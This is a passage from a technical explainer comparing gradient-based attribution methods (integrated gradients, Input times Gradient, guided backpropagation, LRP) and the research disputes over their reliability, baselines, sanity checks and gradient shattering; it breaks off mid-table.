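| Input times Gradient | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepLIFT, zero reference | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Fall in output if the feature is set to zero | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Input times Gradient ranks $a$ first, and integrated gradients ranks $b$ first. Deletion supports integrated gradients, since setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 4. The Input times Gradient attributions sum to 10, which exceeds the output by the size of the bias. Without the bias, the function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a) + 2b$, its output is 10, and Input times Gradient, integrated gradients and deletion all give $(6, 4)$.

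Input times Gradient and integrated gradients can also agree while both giving no credit to a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute without biases as $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, both methods attribute the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, although setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. A rule from economics that averages each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

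### Saturation and thresholds

Biases also explain why the two methods disagree on the one-ReLU network introduced earlier, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where Input times Gradient gives 0 at $x = 2$ and integrated gradients gives 1. The output has saturated, meaning it no longer changes as $x$ increases. A ReLU network without biases cannot saturate in this way when the whole input is scaled up from zero, because doubling the input doubles the output. It can still be flat in one feature, as $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is in $x_2$ in the earlier example. Tanh and sigmoid networks can saturate even without biases because the functions themselves flatten.

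Biases can also make Input times Gradient far too large. In the worked example, the first term is zero until $a$ reaches 1. The score of $a$ is 0 at $a = 0.99$ but 3.03 at $a = 1.01$, where the term itself is only 0.03. Integrated gradients gives 0.03 there. The second DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), describes both saturation and these threshold jumps as faults of Input times Gradient. It says integrated gradients fixes both but takes more computation and can still mislead.

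### The Sensitivity-n experiments

Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called Sensitivity-n to compare the methods on real networks. A map has this property if, for every set $A$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when all of them are set to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in A} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{A=0})$$

When $n$ is the total number of features, this property is completeness with a zero baseline. In the worked example, integrated gradients satisfies it for both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$, while Input times Gradient satisfies it for neither. On a linear model, all the methods satisfy it for every $n$ and give identical maps. On networks whose features interact, no method can satisfy it for every $n$, because one number per feature cannot describe how features act together.

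Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely each method satisfied it. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and calculated the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the actual changes in output. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs per dataset, with $n$ running from 1 to about 80% of the features. They also included Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output.

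The tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, used a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, each trained in four versions with different activation functions. All eight had accuracies between 97.9% and 99.1%, so differences between the maps are unlikely to be due to differences in accuracy. The other tests used colour photographs and film reviews.

| Network | Activation function | Result |
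|---|---|---|
| MNIST networks | ReLU | Epsilon rule identical to Input times Gradient |
| MNIST, fully connected | Tanh | Input times Gradient closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods |
| MNIST networks | Sigmoid, softplus | Epsilon rule fails |
| Inception V3, ImageNet photographs | ReLU | All gradient-based methods often get the sign of a contribution wrong |
| Film reviews, shallow fully connected network | ReLU | All methods equivalent, with near-maximum correlation for almost every $n$ |
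| Film reviews, recurrent network with multiplicative gates | Gates and ReLU | DeepLIFT departs from integrated gradients |

The shallow review network behaved almost like a linear model in which each word adds to the score independently. A benchmark on that network alone would have shown no difference between the methods. Across all the networks, Occlusion-1 did best for very small sets, and its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew.

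For a handwritten zero classified by the sigmoid convolutional network, integrated gradients highlighted the empty centre of the digit, while Occlusion-1 did not. Deleting pixels in Occlusion-1's order changed the output faster at first, but integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. The centre pixels seem to have little effect when deleted individually but a large effect when deleted together, which is why the size of the deleted set matters.

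Setting removed features to zero favours some methods over others. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even on a linear model, Input times Gradient and integrated gradients get the best possible deletion score if the fill value is zero, while different methods are optimal if the fill is random noise. In the MNIST tests, pixels ran from -1 for background to 1 for ink, so zero was mid-grey and "removing" a background pixel made it brighter.

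### The number of steps

Too few points along the path can put features in the wrong order. In the worked example, with $m$ steps at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$, the scores are:

- 1 step: $(6, 4)$, the same as Input times Gradient
- 3 steps: $(4, 4)$, a tie
- 5 steps: $(3.6, 4)$
- 25 steps: $(3.12, 4)$

The exact answer is $(3, 4)$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output equals the numerical error in the integral of the whole gradient. However, errors in the scores of individual features can cancel, so a correct sum doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

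*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) shows that, when scores are assigned to paths inside an image network, the set of highest-scoring paths needs more steps to stabilize than the total does. With 8 steps, the fewest tested, the error in the total was already below 1% of the change in output. For the vast majority of images, the set of highest-scoring paths found with 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with the set found with 512.

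The number of sample points needed depends on the network. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound that grows with how quickly the gradient changes along the path, and places the points to reduce that bound. For a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. A ReLU network without biases needs only one point if the baseline is zero, because the gradient doesn't change along the path.

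### The choice of baseline

More integration steps cannot correct an unsuitable baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores divide up nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can reduce its "elephant" score to zero, but a map that used this photograph as its baseline could contain traces of the microscope. A black image and random noise both contain no signal, yet they give different maps.

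The choice of baseline can change which method scores higher. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with 500 ImageNet photographs. On DiffID (the insertion score minus the deletion score), integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that adapts its path to the network, did clearly better with the zero baseline (0.254) but slightly worse with the blurred one (0.288).

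Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposed finding a baseline for each network by searching for the input that makes its predicted probabilities as even as possible. Tan compared this with other baselines on three networks by replacing the pixels that a map scored positively and measuring how much more uncertain the prediction became, where a larger increase is better.

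| Baseline | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Blurred input | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, same value for every pixel | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, pixels free to differ | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
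| Random map, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

A different baseline performed best on each network, although many of the differences are small. The test also replaced deleted pixels with the maximum-entropy input, which probably favours Tan's own baselines. On the fully connected network, Input times Gradient scored 0.456, well above every version of integrated gradients, so completeness does not guarantee a better result in a deletion test.

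An explicit baseline does make the question clear, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out. The same paper warns against baselines such as an average state of the atmosphere that never occurs, because the network has never learned how to respond to them. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes how each score splits into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. It helps to look at these separately, since a pixel may score low either because the network hardly responds to it or because its colour is close to the baseline's.

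### Networks designed without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, used the scaling argument to design networks on which one backward pass gives exact integrated gradients. They removed the bias from every layer and trained the networks from scratch. Their proof covers ReLU and its leaky variants, which scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero, as well as average pooling, max pooling and skip connections. More generally, if scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$ with $k \ge 1$, integrated gradients equals Input times Gradient divided by $k$, so both methods rank the features in the same order.

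The table shows their results on ImageNet. The last two columns give the average relative difference between Input times Gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
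| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain come from approximating the integral with 128 steps. The large ones are harder to interpret because the measure divides each pixel's difference by its integrated-gradients score, so pixels with scores near zero can dominate the average. It also doesn't measure how much the order of the pixels changed. In addition, the ResNet-50 was a variant without normalisation layers, which add constants in standard networks much as biases do.

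The speed matters most when training uses attribution maps, for example to penalise a network for relying on irrelevant features. In a ResNet-50 test, one training step took 1.12 seconds with Expected Gradients and 32 reference samples, and 0.0086 seconds with the single-pass method. The networks without biases also handled changes in contrast better. Multiplying a preprocessed image by 0.3 multiplies all their logits by 0.3, so the predicted class stays the same and the map changes only in scale. The ordinary AlexNet lost accuracy as contrast fell, and its maps changed.

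These networks always output logits of zero for an all-zero input, and the single-pass method works only with the zero baseline. Hesse and colleagues recommend first checking whether a given model can do without biases. The exact maps also explain the retrained network rather than the original one, and computing integrated gradients exactly does not necessarily make them more faithful.

### Shifting the input

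Changing how the data are recorded can also add or remove a bias. In the worked example, let $a' = a - 1$. The function becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a') + 2b$, which has no bias, and the same case is now $a' = 1$, $b = 2$. Input times Gradient gives $(3, 4)$ instead of $(6, 4)$, so the ranking of the two inputs reverses although the prediction is the same.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this on MNIST. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on pixels that ran from 0 to 1, then made a second network for pixels that ran from -1 to 0. To compensate for the shift $m$, they changed only the biases in the first layer:

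$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T} m$$

The two networks had the same weights and produced the same predictions and gradients for corresponding images. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, while Input times Gradient and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, gave identical maps because the baseline shifted with the images.

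They then added a checkerboard to every image instead of a constant. The black baseline no longer followed the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. With another shift, calculated from the gradient for one chosen digit, they made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation.

The experiment is weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it appears. Tan objects that it shifts the images but not the zero baseline, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. If the baseline shifts too, the distance from baseline to input is unchanged and every point on the new path has the same gradient as the matching point on the old one, so the maps must be identical. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states this as a general property. For example, converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the scores unchanged if the input and the baseline stand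 for the same temperatures as before.

The algebra holds for a checkerboard shift as well as for a constant one. But when Tan reran the experiment with a cross-shaped shift, the map changed even though the baseline had moved. The adjusted network probably did not compensate exactly for the shift, although Tan concluded that such a shift creates an entirely new model. The cat image also required a shift designed for one particular digit, which is more like a deliberate attack than an ordinary preprocessing choice. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to undo the shift would have prevented many of the failures.

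The objection helps Input times Gradient less, because its reference is always zero and users cannot change it. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) repeated the shift on artificial images of square and circular frames, where the correct scores were known. After the shift, the frames had the value 0 and the background -1. Input times Gradient and zero-baseline integrated gradients gave the frames no score and highlighted only their outlines, although the network classified images by the area of the frames. A new network trained on the shifted images gave very similar maps, so the adjusted biases were not the cause. These maps are easier to interpret as comparisons with an all-zero input, but that comparison makes sense only if zero means a feature is absent.

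## Guided backpropagation and deconvolution: rules that depend on ReLU and pooling layers

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution use no baseline and never multiply by the input, so shifting the pixel values does not change their maps. But because they alter the backward pass, they depend on a network's ReLUs and, for deconvolution, on its max-pooling layers.

### The altered rule in numbers

Suppose four ReLUs received the values 1, -2, 3 and -1 on the forward pass, and signals of -5, 4, 2 and -3 now arrive from the layer above.

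| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value | 1 | -2 | 3 | -1 |
| Signal from above | -5 | 4 | 2 | -3 |
| Plain gradient passes | -5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The plain gradient keeps the -5 because the first ReLU was on. The -5 means that a larger value at that ReLU would lower the class score, but guided backpropagation and deconvolution both discard it. Deconvolution also passes the 4 to a ReLU that was off, where a small change would not affect the output.

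Neither method is implementation invariant. For example, the function $f(x) = x$ has a slope of 1 everywhere, and a network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. At $x = -2$, only the second ReLU is active, and it receives a backward signal of -1. Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to 0 at each ReLU, so it returns 0 instead of 1.

### Why the maps look sharp

Plain gradient maps look noisy partly because positive and negative signals cancel. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains geometrically how the guided rule avoids this. A two-pixel image, $x = (1, 0)$, illustrates the explanation. The network has four filters with weights $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.8, -0.6)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, which are all on for this image, and four more with the opposite weights, which are all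 off. Logit A adds the first and fourth filters, subtracts the second and third, and gives each opposite filter the same sign as its partner. Logit B reverses all of logit A's signs.

| Method | Map for logit A | Map for logit B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, -0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1.4, -0.2) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Deconvolution | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A filter is active only if the angle between its weights and the input is less than 90 degrees. Guided backpropagation adds active filters and never subtracts them, so their sum tends to point towards the input. In this example, the cosine similarity between the map and the image is 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Because no filter is subtracted, the map also barely depends on the class. The two logits are exact opposites, and so are their gradients, but their guided maps are almost the same. Deconvolution also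 adds the inactive filters, which cancel the active ones.

### The image-recovery argument

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a general version of this for an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and one fully connected layer, and all its weights are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. With enough filters, the guided map for any logit $k$ approximates the image itself, apart from its overall scale:

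$$s_k^{\mathrm{GBP}}(x) \approx x$$

The plain gradient and deconvolution give random noise on the same network. A guided backpropagation map of a cat photograph can therefore show a clear cat even if the network has learned nothing about cats.

The number of filters needed grows in proportion to the size of each filter and to the inverse square of the permitted error. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, which have 27 weights, on the order of 1,000 filters keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every neuron covers the whole image, so the number needed becomes impractical. Nie and colleagues recovered a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

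Deconvolution does not check whether a ReLU was active in the forward pass, but max pooling largely makes up for this. The pooling switches send each signal back to the largest value in its neighbourhood, which usually comes from an active ReLU because ReLU outputs are never negative. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the deconvolution map changed from noise to a recognisable picture, while the other two maps did not change. This also explains why Springenberg and colleagues' deconvolution maps had no structure when the network had no pooling. Pooling is an imperfect substitute because a neighbourhood may contain no active ReLU or several, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps.

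Extra depth changes little in an untrained network. The signals that reach the first layer still behave approximately like random draws centred on zero, and guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced the cat in fine detail on a VGG-16 with random weights.

The argument for trained networks is looser because it cannot assume random weights. Filters in a trained first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more, leaving a partial copy of the image. To explain why this copy hardly depends on the class, Nie and colleagues point out that two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of weights, and infer that the neurons' maps must be almost the same. That does not follow in general, because two neurons with the same distribution of weights can have their large weights on different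 inputs. Some networks also lack a hidden fully connected layer. In ResNet-50, for example, the only fully connected layer is the one that produces the logits.

The measurements on trained VGG-16 are stronger evidence than this step of the theory. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random logits on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps hardly changed.

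To find which layers the guided backpropagation map depends on, Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights up to the last group of convolutional layers and used random weights in all the layers above. The map was nearly the same as the fully trained network's. Randomising only the first layer blurred the map, and randomising only a middle layer let much of the background back in. The maps therefore depend on the learned filters, which determine which parts of the image remain, but very little on the layers that choose between classes. Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation and deconvolution are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, which is too strong for a trained network because of this dependence on the filters.

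### A version with weaker assumptions

Zheng and colleagues extended the result to a wider group of methods, including some forms of LRP. The weights must be distributed evenly in all directions but need not be Gaussian. For deeper networks, the proof also assumes that the weight vectors within a layer are orthogonal and equal in length. A large random layer nearly meets this condition. Trained VGG-16 departs from it, and its maps resemble the image less closely.

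They tested the weaker assumption by giving VGG-16 three kinds of random weights. Weights drawn from a ring, which favours no direction, reproduced the image about as well as weights drawn from a normal distribution. Weights drawn uniformly between -1 and 1 reproduced it clearly less well and distorted the colours.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps as the part of the input that reaches active neurons, not as importance scores. To test this, they fed guided maps back into a ResNet18 trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. When the network responded to the map much as it had to the photograph, its classification of the photograph was more often correct. This suggests that the maps retain some information about how the network processes an image, but it does not show that a pixel's value in the map measures that pixel's effect.

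### The rank-one argument

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different route to maps that ignore the class. Their theorem concerns the $z^+$ rule, a version of LRP that passes scores down only through positive contributions. At each layer the rule multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, in which each column shows how one neuron's score is divided among the neurons below. Suppose every layer had the same matrix $A$:

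$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^5 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.572 & 0.570 \\ 0.428 & 0.430 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, a score that starts at the left neuron is divided 70 to 30, and one that starts at the right neuron is divided 40 to 60. After five layers the divisions are almost identical, so the map no longer shows where the score started. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one another. Products of matrices with entries of both signs need not converge this way, so the plain gradient and the epsilon rule avoid this problem.

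The proof assumes an infinite sequence of layers whose matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks are finite, but in simulations the convergence was exponentially fast. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. A 1×1 convolution mixes channels only within each position, so the columns converge separately at each position. Larger convolutions overlap, which spreads the effect across the image, but more slowly. The effect is still considerable in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7×7 positions.

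The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation or deconvolution. Their backward ReLU depends on the signal passing through it, so no fixed matrix describes a layer. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested these methods empirically. Using 200 images, they sent pairs of random signals backward from the top of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair along the way. It reached at least 0.99 for almost every altered rule they tested, including these two, but not for DeepLIFT or the epsilon rule. In convolutional layers they measured the similarity at each position separately, so two maps could still spread their scores differently over the image even if the similarity were 1. But when they explained a random logit instead of the correct one, the methods that converged gave almost identical maps, which makes a large difference of this kind unlikely.

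Mixing LRP rules helps on some architectures more than others. With the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the $z^+$ rule below them, the target class affects the intensity of each broad area of a VGG-16 map, but not the details within it. On ResNet-50, the scores still converged across the whole image.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the rank-one explanation, arguing that if it were right, no change to the top layers could alter a map. When they set most of the top-layer weights in VGG-16 to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. However, removing most of the weights can produce columns of zeros or columns at right angles, and the theorem excludes both cases. The experiment does show that these methods are insensitive to random weights but not to every change in the weights.

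### The randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the underlying worry into a test that works for any explanation method. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. They did this in three ways:

- They replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output down to the input, and computed a new map at each stage.
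- They randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.
- They shuffled the training labels, trained the same architecture to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The researchers used Inception v3, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by two measures of visual similarity.

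| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Input times Gradient, integrated gradients | Signs change at once, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported | Some change, but still marks most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, but that guided backpropagation fails, as does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Input times Gradient and integrated gradients fall in between. The rank correlation of their signed maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute values still traced the bird in the photograph because both methods multiply by the input. On handwritten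 digits with a background of zero, even a random gradient multiplied by the image gives a digit-shaped map.

Convolution can produce outlines in a gradient map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is constant in a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

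The claim that guided backpropagation maps stay the same whichever layer is randomised is wrong. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues had kept the maps identical when early layers were random. The claim also conflicts with the blurred map that Nie and colleagues got from a random first layer. But the main finding held in the corrected experiments of Sixt and colleagues, where guided maps stayed the same when the last layer of VGG-16 was random. Deconvolution also failed the test.

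### The dispute over the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the task. A digit image, for example, contains one object on an empty background. A correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the method works. The paper describes the task as a confounder, a common cause of both the trained network and the test images.

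They built tasks where a correct map must differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the added shape. In another, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from one of two groups. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task. In the examples they show, the maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlight the relevant object but not the other, unlike the maps from an untrained network.

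The evidence consists mostly of example maps, without similarity scores over a whole dataset. It is also consistent with Nie and colleagues' findings. Training on the new task can make the convolutional filters discard irrelevant objects, and guided backpropagation shows what the filters keep. Yona and Greenfeld did not test whether a single network's map changes when the user selects another class, which is where guided backpropagation did worst. Their experiments do refute the broader claim that guided maps carry no information about training.

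Randomising from the top down has a separate weakness: it leaves the lower layers and their activations intact, so a neuron with a large activation probably still contributes strongly to the output. Even a good method should therefore produce maps with some similarity before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues make this argument in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Zheng and colleagues report that Binder's group also found that the test ranks methods differently from deletion-type tests, but they doubt that large activations explain the similarity. They passed signals back from only the largest 10% of VGG-16's activations, then from only the smallest 10% above zero. The two sets of maps differed when the signals started in the lower layers but became the same when they started higher up.

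The choice of similarity measure also affects which methods pass. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM scored among the highest on one of the visual measures, next to the two methods that failed, although Adebayo and colleagues count it as a pass. In their calibration, two random maps had a similarity close to zero, so a method that returned fresh random noise each time would pass perfectly. The test therefore favors noisy methods. In 2023, Hedström and colleagues proposed a fix that uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the comparison, with code published under the title *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

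Passing this test is a weak requirement, and a method can fail it for several reasons. But direct comparisons between logits are also evidence against using guided backpropagation or deconvolution to explain why a network chose one class over another. The objection matters less for other uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where low-level features may be informative enough and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

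### Networks without ReLU

Guided backpropagation is not well defined for GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that most transformers use. For the four forward values in the first table, GELU's slopes are about 1.08, -0.09, 1.01 and -0.08, so the ordinary backward pass turns the signals -5, 4, 2 and -3 into -5.42, -0.34, 2.02 and 0.25. No unit is completely off, and the second and fourth signals change sign.

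The guided rule could remove negative signals before or after multiplying by the slope. With ReLU the order makes no difference, because the slope is always 0 or 1. With GELU, removing them before gives (0, -0.34, 2.02, 0) and removing them after gives (0, 0, 2.02, 0.25), and the original papers give no reason to prefer either. A transformer also has no max pooling to give deconvolution the forward-pass information that its ReLU rule leaves out.

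Programs commonly implement guided backpropagation by finding a network's ReLU layers and replacing their backward rule. If the network has none, a program that doesn't check for this returns the plain gradient labeled as guided backpropagation, so the user may not notice the problem. The same can happen in a ReLU network if the program looks for ReLU layers but the model's code calls ReLU as a function.

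Published scores suggest that this has happened in at least one benchmark. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) lists the plain gradient and guided backpropagation as separate methods on ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base and the image half of CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives the results for 5,000 ImageNet images. The information curve measures how the model's confidence recovers as the highest-scoring regions of a blurred image come back into focus. Infidelity compares the effect a map predicts for random changes to the image with their actual effect.

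| Network | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Information curve | Infidelity | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.402 | 0.087 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50 | Guided backpropagation | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.619 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| ViT-Base | Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.546 | 0.096 | 0.336 |
| ViT-Base | Guided backpropagation | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.546 | 0.098 | 0.338 |
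| CLIP | Plain gradient | 0.173 | 0.093 | 0.463 | 0.139 | 0.351 |
| CLIP | Guided backpropagation | 0.173 | 0.093 | 0.463 | 0.143 | 0.352 |

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient differ in every column on ResNet-50. On both transformers, their first three scores match to three decimal places, and the last two, which involve random changes to the input, differ only slightly. This is probably because the transformers had no ReLU for the guided rule to change, so both rows describe the plain gradient. Kowsar and colleagues describe their guided backpropagation as a change to the backward pass at ReLUs, which is consistent with this. On medical images, the two methods get different scores under the ViT-Base heading, such as 0.203 and 0.224 for insertion on tissue slides. The benchmark used other networks there, labelled MedViT-Base, and they would produce such a difference if they contain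 some ReLU layers.

The same doubt applies to some randomisation tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that explanations of the detector EfficientDet-D0, which normally uses swish, another smooth activation function, passed. If the code for guided backpropagation altered only ReLUs, it would have computed the plain gradient on this network, and the pass would apply to that method instead. The convolutional networks that Klein and colleagues tested don't have this problem because they contain ReLUs.

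Users of a library such as Captum, which collects attribution methods for PyTorch, can check for this by computing both maps for a few inputs and comparing the signed values before any rescaling. If the maps are identical, the guided rule probably never took effect.

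## Depth, skip connections, normalisation and training: what makes a gradient noisy or informative

A gradient-based map cannot be more informative than the gradient it is computed from. In a deep network, the gradient can change almost completely between two nearly identical inputs. How quickly it changes depends on the network's depth, skip connections, normalisation and training.

### Gradient shattering

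In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how depth affects gradients in untrained ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between -2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and its value at one input did not help predict its value at the next, an effect they call shattering. In a 50-layer network with skip connections, the derivative was noisier than with one hidden layer but less noisy than in the 24-layer network.

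With random weights, the paths through the network that add up to the gradient contribute independently, so the gradients at two inputs resemble each other only as far as the same paths are switched on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Half of the neurons that are on for the first input are then also on for the second, and after $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is

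$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L}$$

A skip connection adds a route that is open for every input. In each layer, the skip and the neurons contribute equally to the size of the gradient, but two inputs share all of the skip's contribution and only half of the neurons'. The correlation between their gradients is therefore multiplied by 3/4 at each layer instead of 1/2. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values to a standard mean and spread over a batch of examples. In networks with skip connections, it makes the correlation decay much more slowly, to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers.

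| Layers | Plain network | Skip connections | Skip connections and batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | about 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.003 | about 0.22 |
| 50 | below $10^{-15}$ | 0.0000006 | about 0.14 |

Some networks also multiply each layer's contribution by a small constant before adding it to the skip connection. A constant of 0.1 raises the predicted correlation in a 100-layer network from 0.1 to 0.7.

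In a plain network, batch normalisation makes shattering worse. Without it, most neurons in layer 50 are either always on or always off, whatever the input, so they behave almost linearly. Batch normalisation makes most neurons switch on for about half of the inputs. This uses the ReLUs more efficiently but breaks up the pattern of active neurons that neighbouring inputs shared.

The theory covers untrained, fully connected networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They also measured convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 photographs. As depth increased, the gradients for different images came to resemble random noise much faster in networks without skip connections.

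### Why SmoothGrad helps some networks more than others

Balduzzi and colleagues were interested in training, not attribution maps, but their correlations suggest when SmoothGrad should work. Suppose that the gradients at the noisy copies of an image have a correlation of $\rho$. A share $\rho$ of their variance is common to all copies, and averaging keeps it. The remaining $1-\rho$ differs from copy to copy, and averaging over $n$ copies divides it by $n$. With 50 copies, the common share changes as follows:

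| Correlation between copies | Common share before averaging | Common share after averaging |
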